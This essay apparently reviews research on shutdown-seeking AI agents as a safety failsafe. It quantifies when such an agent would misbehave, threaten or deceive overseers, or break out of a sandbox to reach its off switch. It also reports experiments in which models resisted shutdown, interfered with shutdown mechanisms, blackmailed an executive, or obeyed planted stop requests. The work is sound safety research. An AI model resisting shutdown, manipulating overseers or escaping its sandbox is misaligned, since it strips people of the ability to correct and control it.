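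The reward-collecting agent is especially hard to predict. In training, it could get a reward only by turning itself off. After release, it might find a way to change the record of its rewards directly, and would then have a reason to stay on and keep changing it.

Gwern thought the last goal in the table was the likely outcome for a model trained on many kinds of task. Such a model would learn to press the button in the one environment where pressing it is rewarded. It would detect almost immediately when it was in a different environment, and would have no reason to look for a button there.

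Developers can rule out some of these goals by varying the training. If they include disconnected buttons that earn nothing, an agent that likes pressing buttons will score badly. If they include levers, typed commands and web pages, an agent attached to one kind of switch will also score badly. But each variation rules out only the goals that would make an agent behave differently from one that aims at shutdown. An agent that had learned to press whatever shutdown switches appear in training could still pass all of them.

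An argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad sets out and criticises, suggests that the agent would be unlikely to keep the intended goal in an unfamiliar setting. Suppose the agent reaches a state it never met in training, from which it can either shut down or move to other states where it can remain. If the agent is patient enough, then for any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice there, swapping some of the function's values produces another function that fits the training record equally well but makes one of the other states best. With nine such states, each function that favours shutdown has nine alternatives that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of the ten, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of preferring shutdown.

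Thorstad objected that training does not make all these functions equally likely. A shutdown reward gives another reason to doubt the swap, which works only if the training record does not determine the value of shutdown. If the agent has shut down thousands of times and received a large reward each time, a function that gives shutdown a low value no longer fits the record. But this reason holds only if the agent treats the new way of shutting down as the same outcome as the old one, and the agents in the table differ on that.

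### Valuing the steps towards shutdown

Training can also go wrong by making the agent value the steps that lead to shutdown for their own sake. An agent behind a strong barrier might never reach the button by trial and error, so its developers would be tempted to reward it for progress toward the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that such rewards can lead to very bad results.

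Their model has three states. In the first, the agent waits, with a small chance ε at each step of moving to the second. The second is a stepping stone, where the agent can either stay or move on to the third, the goal. From the goal, it returns to waiting. The true rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for the stepping stone and a large number M for the goal.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete the cycle and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the developers mistakenly give it 5 for being on the stepping stone. Completing the cycle then appears to earn about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. In this example, any mistaken reward above about 0.99 has the same effect. Since the true reward is −1, that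 is an error of about 2, or 2% of the reward for the goal.

Theorem 1 in their paper generalises this to rewards that partly reflect how good a state is in itself and partly how much good it leads to. Even if the second part makes up only a small fixed share of the reward, the agent ends up with the worst possible result when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The error can also come from people's judgements. Developers often show people two behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. A person may prefer the one that leaves the agent closer to its goal, but a common fitting method takes this preference to mean that being close is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, this method learns only how much good a state leads to. Goldstein and Robinson's recipe avoids this source of error because a computer can record each press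 without asking anyone's opinion.

Marklund and colleagues apply their idea to shutdown informally. People who want an agent to shut down may give it small rewards for steps toward shutdown, and the agent may then stay on so it can keep taking those steps. Shutdown is an extreme case of a goal that the agent cannot revisit often, because the agent earns no more reward after reaching it.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for shutting down and 1 for every step it spends at the control panel that holds the switch. With a discount of γ, standing at the panel forever is worth 1 / (1 − γ). At a discount of 0.9 this is 10, so the agent shuts down. At 0.995 it is 200, so the agent never presses the switch. The two options are worth the same at 0.99, the discount that produced careful work in the earlier example. A discount high enough for careful work can therefore also lead the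 agent to put off shutdown forever. A penalty of more than 1 per step would solve the problem here, because the agent's net reward for each step at the panel would then be negative.

This has happened to at least one trained agent, though with a different goal. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain that completing the level ended the game and all further reward, whereas the agent could repeatedly collect the learned reward for being at the top of the ladder.

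An agent that behaved like this near its off switch would be a failed tripwire. It would also have a reason to resist overseers who tried to turn it off, because shutdown would end its small rewards. Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding progress in a way that does not change which behaviour is best overall. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method for this, but it requires developers to design the extra rewards deliberately, so it does not help with errors they have not noticed.

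### Whether shutdown behaviour survives a small change

An agent that shut down reliably in testing might still behave differently after release. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two results about agents that reach a "safe state" in one setting and then move to a slightly different setting. They choose a set of safe states, such as being off, that the agent can never leave once it enters them. Developers can make the definition stricter, for instance by counting only shutdowns in which the agent has not created any remote subagents. Gunter and colleagues mention the suicidal agents of Martin and colleagues as a possible starting point, but note that such agents are not very useful.

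The first result covers agents that get close to the highest possible reward. Suppose every agent that scores within ε of the maximum in one setting reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every agent that scores within ε/2 of the maximum reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average (Theorem 5.7). Two settings are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other, with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same chances of leading to similar states.

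The theorem also requires the new setting to have no unsafe state that closely resembles a safe one. To show why, Gunter and colleagues replace the off state with one in which the agent is "playing dead". It does nothing at almost every step, but it can choose an action with a tiny chance of waking it up. If that chance is 0.001, the agent appears to be off for a thousand steps on average and then becomes active again. They can make the new setting as similar to the old one as they like by reducing the chance of waking, yet a near-optimal agent never reaches a safe state (Theorem 5.10).

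Overseers could create such a setting by replacing a real off switch with a sleep mode. The agent in the example can gain something by waking up, so the danger is greater for an agent with a secondary goal, as in Conitzer's design, than for one whose only goal is to be off.

The second result covers an agent whose behaviour is already fixed, such as a language model that developers have stopped training. Small changes to its surroundings can suddenly raise the probability that it eventually shuts down, but they cannot suddenly lower it. For small enough changes, the fall in that probability is less than the size of the change multiplied by:

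B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

λ measures how long the agent tends to take to reach a safe state (Theorem 6.5). A value near 0 means it gets there quickly, and a value near 1 means it may take a very long time. With one safe state, B is 6 when λ is 0.5, 110 when λ is 0.9, and 10,100 when λ is 0.99. A change of size 0.0001 could therefore lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.06 percentage points when λ is 0.5 and 1.1 points when λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.99, the limit is more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee is much stronger for an agent that shuts down quickly, so training an agent to do so with a discounted reward has a second advantage.

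Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. An agent also counts as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while, or does harm, before it shuts down. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling a test from real use, which makes the two settings less similar to the model.

Neither theorem addresses the five goals in the earlier table. The first requires developers to know which reward the agent is pursuing, which they can't determine from the training record. The second covers only inputs close to those used in testing, and replacing a button with a web page is probably too large a change.

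### Trained agents that want the episode to end

Machine learning researchers have accidentally produced a crude form of shutdown-seeking in imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one family of methods, a second program estimates how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on that estimate. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reported in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these rewards have a hidden bias.

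The bias comes from the sign of the reward. Depending on the formula, the agent's rewards can be all positive or all negative, while the end of an episode usually counts as 0. As in the theory of Martin and colleagues, the agent is led to prolong the episode if rewards are positive and to end it early if they are negative.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tests for learning algorithms, reduces the problem to three states in one of its tests. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, which reveals the bias.

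In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) trained agents in small simulated rooms. In one condition, the agents had no information from the demonstrations and received the same penalty at every step, so they could improve their score only by ending the episode sooner. The table shows how often they still completed the task.

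| Room | What ends the episode early | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Reaching the goal | 100% |
| Locked door | Reaching the goal, after finding a key and opening the door | 25% |
| Four doors, task is to open the red one | Opening any door | 38% |
| Two doors, task is to open red and then blue | Opening the blue door | 0% |
| Room with lava | Reaching the goal or touching the lava | 65% |

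The first two rooms resemble Goldstein and Robinson's barrier, because the agent can stop early only by doing the job. In the empty room, an agent whose only reason to reach the goal was to stop learned to reach it every time. With a locked door in the way, it succeeded in only a quarter of the tests, so the incentive to stop did not reliably teach it a longer sequence of steps.

In the other three rooms, the agent could stop without completing the task. Jena and colleagues explain that in the room with four doors, it went to the nearest one, which is red about a quarter of the time. (They give its success rate as 25% in their discussion and 38% in their table of results.) In the room with lava, the penalty gave the agent no reason to prefer the goal to the lava if both were equally close. Similarly, negative rewards give an agent no reason to prefer a safe way of ending itself to a destructive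 one.

Including the demonstrations raised the results in these three rooms to 83–93%. A different reward, which could be positive or negative, raised them to 91–97%. The experiment was small, with three trained agents per method and 20 test runs for each. We also can't tell which goal the agents learned, because nobody tested them in a room with an unfamiliar kind of exit.

A search of papers posted since 2025 found no test of an agent trained or prompted to seek its own shutdown. The closest was *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which examines a small language model that must choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The method changes the model's internal activity to make STOP more likely, while trying not to change its answers to other questions. Accepting shutdown more often in these scenarios does not show that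 the model wants it, and the paper likewise cautions that choosing KEEP does not show a motive to survive.

### How current models respond to a request to stop

The following experiments show some of the habits that a shutdown reward would have to overcome, although nobody trained the models to want shutdown. Ordinary training may even work against such a reward, since Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback.

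Biyani and colleagues found low average failure rates, between 0.8% and 3.6%, but a single model's rate could vary widely from one set of tests to another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with a request to stop in 0.9% of tests on one set of coding tasks and 11.7% on the other. In recorded sessions with real developers, it failed to comply with a plain request to stop 18.2% of the time.

The wording of the request mattered too. In all three settings, the models were most compliant when told the task had been cancelled. This suggests that they keep working partly because the task is unfinished. Some models treated a warning that they had nearly used up their budget as a deadline and hurried to finish, even though the warning included an instruction to stop.

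Biyani and colleagues also tested whether models would stop when they should not. They hid a shutdown request, as an attacker might, in files and query results that the models read while working. The table compares the results with those for genuine requests on the same tasks. In both cases, the models had no way to check where a request came from.

| Model | Failed to comply with a genuine request | Stopped for a planted request |
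|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models most likely to stop for a genuine request were often also the most likely to stop for a planted one, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both. With only 32 planted requests per model, small differences in the last column mean little. A signature check lets a model tell genuine requests from planted ones, but in the main tests the models could choose whether to use it. An optional check suits a model that wants to avoid stopping by mistake. A shutdown-seeking agent would have a reason to accept a forged request without checking, so its overseers would have to make the check mandatory.

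*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the experiments with maths problems that Thorstad discusses. In more than 100,000 trials, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even with an explicit instruction not to. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that the models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

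Thorstad's view that unclear instructions explain much of this resistance draws on Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once the model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down, doing anything except asking for it straight away counted as non-compliance, even trying to submit its answers early. Across 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions, the model complied 7% of the time with no advance warning, 84% of the time when the user had told it to allow a shutdown, and every time when the user made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else.

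It also complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and the clarified instructions worked equally well on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied in every run when the shutdown request came only after they had submitted their answers. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, but allows that the models may have a mild preference for staying on. The models may also have recognised the set-up as a test. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini disobeyed an instruction to allow shutdown, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

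One commenter on the post disagreed with this reading, arguing that the models did work out that staying on would help them finish, and that the clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. The commenter added that developers could not write such an instruction for every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the results were what one would expect from models that follow instructions and reason about their immediate task, and were not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

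Both sides attribute the models' resistance to the unfinished task. In Goldstein and Robinson's exchange, a shutdown-seeking agent finishes its work before the shutdown, an order that all three models followed without exception. A tripwire is harder to comply with, because the agent may gain a dangerous capability in the middle of a job and would then have to abandon the job at once. These models resisted most in that situation, and a shutdown reward would have to be strong enough to reverse their resistance.

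## Which route to shutdown the agent would take

Suppose training works and the agent wants to be shut down. It could do the work its overseers asked for and wait for them to shut it down as promised, get past the barrier and reach the off switch itself, or behave so badly that people turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson think overseers can make honest work the easiest option. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that cannot press its own off switch will behave badly to get people to press it. Neither side gives numbers for how these routes compare, although the agent's choice depends heavily on them.

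### Comparing the routes

Suppose that being off is worth 1 to the agent, and that each day of waiting multiplies this value by 0.95. The overseers ask for 20 days of work in return for shutdown, and the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that they will keep their word. If it misbehaves instead, there is a 90% chance that they will turn it off within a day. It gets no second chance if the overseers break their promise, or if they leave it running after it misbehaves. The two plans are worth:

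Work: 0.95^20 × 0.95 = 0.34

Misbehaviour: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

Misbehaviour is worth much more to the agent than honest work because it leads to shutdown much faster, even though shutdown is slightly less likely. Overseers could ask for less work, but honest work is the better plan only if the job takes two days or less. They could also refuse to turn off an agent that misbehaves, but they would have to refuse nearly two thirds of the time to make honest work the better plan, which defeats the purpose of an off switch.

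The agent could also spend a day on the barrier before it starts work. If p is the chance that this attempt succeeds, the plan is worth:

0.95 × (p + (1 − p) × 0.34)

This beats going straight to work if p is above about 2.7%. The threshold falls to about 0.24% for a 60-day job and rises to about 6.9% for a job with ten days left. The barrier is therefore most tempting at the start of a long job, and overseers can make it less tempting by splitting the work into short jobs that each end in a shutdown.

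All these figures change if the agent is more patient.

| Daily discount | Value of work | Value of misbehaviour | Chance of success needed to justify a day at the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 3.5% |
| 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2.1% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.95 | 0.90 | Any chance at all |

The agent prefers work to misbehaviour when its discount factor is above about 0.997. Its choice then depends mainly on how likely each plan is to end in shutdown, and these overseers are more likely to keep a promise than to react to misbehaviour. But an agent that doesn't discount at all loses nothing by trying to get past the barrier, so it tries that first, however small its chance of success.

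In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law could ensure that people can stop dangerous machines, Perez (2026) repeats Thornley's warning that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its shutdown button. The warning is right if the agent would stay on without manipulating the button. But in the exchange that Goldstein and Robinson propose, honest work also ends in shutdown, so patience can strengthen the agent's incentive to work honestly.

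The example supports Soares and colleagues if the agent is in a hurry, which training may well cause. A discounted shutdown reward trains an agent to press its switch promptly, as Conitzer wants an agent to do when it has just left its sandbox. The same haste makes provoking the overseers more attractive than 20 days of work. The example gives some support to Goldstein and Robinson if the agent is very patient and trusts its overseers, although such an agent will also try to get past the barrier even when it is unlikely to succeed.

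### Threats that cost the agent nothing

An agent may be able to get people to turn it off just by making a credible threat, without doing any damage. When Goldstein posted the 2023 draft on LessWrong, one reader objected that the agent would have a strong incentive to anger people whenever that was easier than doing its job. Another reader didn't see why the risk was greater than with any other goal that depends on what people do, and thought people should commit to shutting such an agent down as soon as it made a plausible threat. They would lose the agent's work, but the reader thought this policy would steadily improve alignment over time.

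The first reader replied by comparing two agents that threaten serious harm. One wants money for a staples factory, and the other wants to be shut down. The first agent takes a risk by making the threat, because people are likely to respond by trying to turn it off, and if they succeed it will never make any staples. The second agent takes no such risk, because people would defend themselves by turning it off, which is what it is demanding.

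The reader added that the second agent's threats are more likely to work, because shutting it down ends whatever harm it is doing, while people who give in to the first agent have to trust it to keep its side of the bargain. The reader also saw no compelling reason for the second agent to stop at threats, since greater harm would make people more likely to shut it down.

Committing to shut the agent down as soon as it makes a threat answers the last point fairly well, because an agent whose threat is certain to work has no reason to carry it out. But the policy makes the agent useless. In the example, the agent values an immediate shutdown at 1 and 20 days of work at 0.34, so it would make a threat on the first morning and never start the job. Even the most patient agent in the table would rather make the threat, since it values honest work at only 0.95.

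There is some evidence that language models will make threats when their continued operation is at stake. Perez recounts a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, who placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them. Depending on the model, they blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. Those models were trying to stay on, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model that wanted to be off would do the same. Biyani and colleagues recommend that future tests let agents influence whether and when someone sends a shutdown request. They are concerned with agents that would try to prevent a request, but the same kind of test could detect an agent that tries to provoke one.

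Encouraging shutdown is not always bad behaviour, which is why Thorstad does not require agents to avoid it. Gunter and colleagues describe a standard, shutdown instructability, that requires an agent to ensure that people order it to shut down whenever leaving it on would do more harm than good. A shutdown-seeking agent would often meet this requirement, but it would also seek shutdown when it was doing safe and valuable work. Gunter and colleagues' own, weaker definition of safety would not rule this out, because it allows an agent to influence the decision inappropriately as long as it eventually shuts down.

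### From harmless manipulation to better barriers

In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that manipulation was not a decisive objection, because an agent that succeeded in manipulating people would not do them significant harm. They wrote that the agent would simply shut down, and the developers could start again with another one. This argument leaves out what the agent would do to get itself shut down, which is what worried their readers.

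The published paper gives a different answer, presenting the objection as a possible dilemma. Manipulation might make the agent unsafe by hurting people, or not useful by leading them to keep turning it off. Goldstein and Robinson extend the problem to other capabilities. For example, an agent that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or frighten its overseers instead of opening the safe that holds its switch.

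Goldstein and Robinson treat all this as evidence of how hard it is to build the barrier correctly. In their example, the overseers want pictures of cute animals, but the agent produces disturbing pictures so that they will turn it off. The overseers do so, then build a new version that gets a lower reward for misbehaving than for doing the job. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the shutdown goal lets developers fail safely and try again. For the objection to be decisive, a critic would have to show that nobody can design an effective barrier. They are open to this possibility for superintelligent agents, but doubt that anyone could easily produce a good argument for it. They also suggest that shutdown-seeking agents that have already passed safety checks could help design barriers for new ones.

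Trying again works well when the failure is a disturbing picture, but much less well if the first failure does serious damage, and whether failures will be safe is the point in dispute. A repair may also cover only the kind of provocation that the overseers have seen. Thornley raised the same difficulty about training agents not to interfere with their buttons. Goldstein and Robinson also seem to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Developers need a reason to think that a particular barrier will work before they rely on it, and the absence of a proof that every barrier must fail isn't such a reason.

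A better defence follows from how the barrier is supposed to work. If any seriously harmful capability also opens the barrier, then an agent able to do serious harm can already reach its switch. In the example, an immediate shutdown is worth 1 and misbehaviour 0.86, so the agent presses the switch. Only agents too weak to get through the barrier would still misbehave to provoke a shutdown. They could be a great nuisance, because producing offensive or useless work takes hardly any capability, but they should not be able to do much damage. The most dangerous case is an agent that can do serious harm in a way the barrier's designers did not anticipate. The manipulation objection is therefore a safety concern only to the extent that the barrier has gaps, but it is much harder to answer as an objection about usefulness.

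Overseers also have to be careful about what they reinforce. Perez cites a finding by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them. If developers reward every shutdown, they reinforce misbehaviour each time they turn off an agent that has misbehaved. They can avoid this by withholding the reward in those cases, but then they have to recognise misbehaviour, and a computer can no longer assign the reward just by recording shutdowns.

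### Slow, happy and sad shutdowns

The published paper's main suggestion for discouraging misbehaviour is a slow shutdown. The overseers first cut the agent's computing power to almost nothing, so it can't keep manipulating anyone or speed up its own shutdown, and they turn it off completely only later. An agent that expects this may decide that doing the work is a more effective route to shutdown than misbehaving.

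In the example, the agent would have to wait about 19 days for shutdown after misbehaving, instead of one, before honest work became the better plan. With that delay, misbehaviour is worth 0.9 × 0.95^19, or about 0.3396, which is just below the 0.3406 that work is worth. The delay has to be nearly as long as the job, so a year-long project would require a delay of about a year.

A slow shutdown is a promising answer to the argument about threats. That argument assumes that people can defend themselves only by giving the agent what it wants. With a slow shutdown, they can immediately stop the agent from doing harm but still make it wait for its reward. Perez, writing about agents that resist being stopped, describes another way to prevent harm. A model only produces output, and a surrounding program turns that output into action. People can therefore stop the action by revoking a credential,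 closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Overseers could do this to a shutdown-seeking agent and leave the model running, so that misbehaving would not get it shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson do not discuss how the agent would measure the delay. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards by the number of steps an agent takes, and an agent that is almost off takes very few. Suppose the agent runs at 1% of its normal speed for 18 days. If it counts its own steps, the wait is equivalent to less than a fifth of a normal day and reduces the value of shutdown by only about 1%. Misbehaviour would still be worth about 0.85. The overseers would need an agent that cares about calendar time and does not count being almost off as good enough.

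The 2023 draft included a different proposal in a footnote that the published paper leaves out. The agent's goal would be to get a "happy" shutdown and avoid a "sad" one, with a separate button for each. Overseers could then threaten a manipulative agent with the sad shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson thought this might help with agents that refused to obey as well as with agents that harmed people in order to be shut down.

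In the example, where a happy shutdown is worth 1, a sad one has to be worth less than about 0.40 for misbehaving to be a worse plan than working. But an agent with one day of work left can expect 0.90 from finishing, so it would lose a lot if its overseers pressed the sad button and would have a reason to stop them. This is the ordinary off switch problem, limited to the sad button.

Punishing misbehaviour with a slow or sad shutdown may also change how the agent misbehaves. An agent that wants to provoke its overseers has to let them see what it is doing. Once visible misbehaviour no longer helps the agent, it does better to deceive them without being caught, for instance by making unfinished work look finished. Overseers might find this deception harder to deal with than open provocation.

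### Strict priority and the agent that never starts work

An agent that never provokes or deceives anyone could still waste time looking for a way to shut down. How much time it wastes depends on how its designers combine the shutdown goal with the useful task.

Conitzer's agent ranks shutdown first and the task second. Taken literally, this is a lexicographic preference, meaning that the agent compares its options by their chance of shutdown and considers the task only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that with such a preference, even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second. For example, the agent would choose no work and a 1.0001% chance of shutdown over 100 days of productive work and a 1% chance.

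Shakerinava and colleagues consider agents that put safety first. In their example, an agent chooses between paths, some of which carry a 10% risk of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward to take the safer path. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes after the reward. This makes sense if the first objective is to avoid disaster, since an agent can often avoid disaster and then do its work.

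An agent whose first objective is shutdown does its work only if nothing else it could do would improve its chance of shutdown at all. Goldstein and Robinson assume, in their argument about entrenchment, that the agent gives every possible event a probability above zero. Such an agent can always think of something else to try. It might repeat an attempt that has failed a thousand times, because it cannot be certain that the next one will fail.

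Conitzer wants the agent to shut down quickly, so a day spent working counts as a loss if the agent could have spent it on the barrier. If the agent cared only about whether it would eventually shut down, and the barrier would still be there tomorrow, it could put off its next attempt by a day without reducing its chances. The task would then break the tie, so the agent would work today, and perhaps every day after that. Strict priority could therefore produce an agent that never works or one that never tries to get past the barrier, depending on how its designers word the first goal.

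### Giving shutdown a finite weight

Ordinary expected-utility theory rules out strict priority with an assumption called continuity. An agent might rank three outcomes from best to worst: it is off, it is on and has done a day's work, or it is on and has done nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good for the agent as the middle one. If being off is worth 1,000, a day's work 10 and doing nothing 0, that gamble is a 1% chance of being off. For an agent that gives shutdown strict priority, any chance of being off above zero is better than the day's work and a chance of zero is worse, so no gamble is equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that dropping continuity allows preferences that can't be represented by a single number and require a list of numbers, compared in order.

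Designers can avoid the problem by keeping continuity and giving shutdown a large but finite weight. Suppose being off is worth 1,000, a day's work is worth 10, and the work that would remain after that day is worth 200. For now, ignore discounting. If p is the chance that a day's attempt on the barrier succeeds, the agent compares:

Work today: 10 + 200 = 210

Try the barrier: 1,000p + 200 × (1 − p)

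The attempt is worth more than working only if p is above 1.25%, so an agent with a smaller chance works instead. If shutdown were worth a million, the threshold would be about 0.001%. As the weight on shutdown rises further, the agent behaves increasingly like one that gives shutdown strict priority.

Giving shutdown a finite weight does not stop the agent from provoking its overseers. The same formula applies to anything that might get the agent turned off, so a day of misbehaviour is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.25% chance of succeeding. This is a weakness of the version of Conitzer's design in which the agent works for the sake of the task without being promised anything, because such an agent has little to lose by angering its overseers. Promising it shutdown at the end of the job as well gives it more to lose. If the agent is 95% sure the overseers will keep their word, finishing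 the job is worth 210 + 950 = 1,160. Misbehaviour with a 90% chance of success is worth 900 + 20 = 920, even if the agent can go back to work when the misbehaviour fails. Conitzer presents the task and the promise as alternatives, but in this example a patient agent behaves better when its designers use both.

A finite weight can also stop working if the task becomes too valuable. If a new project raised the value of the agent's remaining work to 1,200, the agent would prefer to stay on even with the switch in front of it, and would have the usual reason to resist being turned off. Soares and colleagues described the same failure in their example of an agent that wins the lottery. Designers could prevent it by capping the total value of the task below 1,000, if they could get a trained agent to respect the cap.

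In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want it to be impermissible for an agent to evade an instruction to shut down, however valuable its task. In their model this requires an infinitely large difference in utility, so they give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task.

Benavoli and colleagues give strict priority to obeying the person's instruction, whereas the strict ranking Conitzer describes gives it to being off. Their agent prefers to be off if the person has told it to shut down, and to stay on if the person has told it to carry on. It therefore gains nothing by searching for its off switch after someone has told it to work, which avoids the wasted effort that strict priority for being off creates. But the failsafe is no longer automatic, because somebody has to notice the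 danger and give the instruction.

### Whether designers can prevent wasted effort

Conitzer acknowledges that the agent might spend all its time trying to shut itself down, and thinks this could well happen with a straightforward version of the idea on one of today's language models. But Conitzer thinks developers should be able to arrange things so that after a short period of trying, the agent's best choice is clearly to give up and work on the task, at least for a good while. Companies will also want AI systems that make near-optimal decisions, especially when handling customers' purchases, so future agents will probably give up when they should.

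With finite weights, this is plausible. Suppose solving a puzzle opens the barrier, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it is capable of solving it. If a capable agent has a 95% chance of solving the puzzle on any given day, the first day's attempt has a 19% chance of success, well above the 1.25% threshold. If that attempt fails, the agent can be fairly sure it isn't capable. A second attempt would have about a 1.2% chance of success, which is below the threshold, so the agent goes to work after losing one day.

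An agent wastes more time on a slower puzzle. If a capable agent has only a 10% chance of solving the puzzle each day, it learns very little from one failure and keeps trying for six days before it gives up. To avoid a late shutdown, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an agent solves immediately or never. These are therefore also the best kind for keeping the agent productive.

Conitzer's answer fails if shutdown has strict priority over the agent's other goals. The agent's chance of success falls with each failure but never reaches zero, so giving up is never the best choice as long as the agent wants to shut down quickly. The developers would have to give the agent's goals finite weights or limit how long it may spend on the barrier. A time limit would be simple to state, but it would be another instruction the agent has to follow against its main goal.

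The argument from commercial incentives is weaker than the argument about puzzles. A company wants the agent to make good decisions about the task, but it has several ways to get more work out of an agent that keeps trying to leave. It could teach the agent to judge its chances better, as Conitzer hopes. It could also reduce the weight on shutdown or strengthen the barrier, and either change would make the failsafe less sensitive. Conitzer worries that a company might strengthen the barrier, or leave out the shutdown goal altogether for the small benefit of an agent that spends no time trying to break out.

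### The safety tax

Goldstein and Robinson discuss the same commercial problem in terms of a "safety tax", the benefits people give up in return for safety. They point out that the safest option would be no AI at all. The higher the tax, the more reason firms have to develop AI without the safety measure, and even a few firms that do so could create serious risks.

The safety tax on a shutdown-seeking agent could be almost any size, depending on the details. An agent that spends one day on the barrier before a 20-day job takes 5% longer. The agent in the first example, with a daily discount of 0.95, does none of the job because it prefers to misbehave. Thorstad criticised the high safety tax of other shutdown methods, and until somebody builds a shutdown-seeking agent, there is no reason to think its tax would be low.

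Goldstein and Robinson propose to avoid the tax by separating development from deployment. Developers would begin with shutdown-seeking agents, which are unlikely to harm people, and use them to test how they build AI. Once they had thoroughly checked the process, they would use it to build and release agents with other final goals, such as making paperclips. The released agents would have no reason to manipulate users into turning them off. Developers would also get many chances to build advanced AI safely instead of having to succeed the first time.

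Shutdown-seeking agents could be unusually good at testing some safeguards, such as sandboxes. An agent that wants to stay on may hide a hole it finds in its sandbox until after its release. If the hole leads to the off switch, a shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to use it immediately, which would show the developers where it is.

Other parts of the process are much harder to test this way. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the released agents would lack a shutdown goal to act as a tripwire. Those agents would also have the ordinary reason to stay on. Developers could learn little from the earlier tests about whether the released agents would resist shutdown, because the tested agents would have had the goal of being shut down. Successfully training that goal also wouldn't show that the developers could train the other one, since a shutdown goal is supposed to be easier to specify.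 The two-step plan therefore avoids the tax mainly by giving up the failsafe in the agents that people would use.

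## Whether the agent would stop before it became dangerous

A safety tax is justified only if the failsafe works, meaning the agent switches itself off before it can do serious harm. Conitzer's informal proof that this would always happen rests on four assumptions, stated to show how much has to go right.

### The theorem

The theorem describes an AI system by a list of numbers that measure how good it is at different things. One list is lower than another if each of its numbers is lower. A list is dangerous if a system with those abilities could break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people, release more AI systems into the world or do anything else dangerous. Conitzer assumes that for every dangerous list c, there is a lower list a such that:

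- (a) Any system with abilities a or higher can get out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) Developers will at some point try a system whose abilities, b, lie between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones.
- (c) A system with abilities b will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press its shutdown button.
- (d) Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

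The theorem is that developers will never create a system with dangerous abilities. Suppose they did create one, with abilities c. By (b), they had already tried a weaker system with abilities b. By (a), that system could get out of the inner sandbox, and by (c), it did so and turned itself off. By (d), the developers then stopped creating stronger systems, so they cannot have created the one with abilities c.

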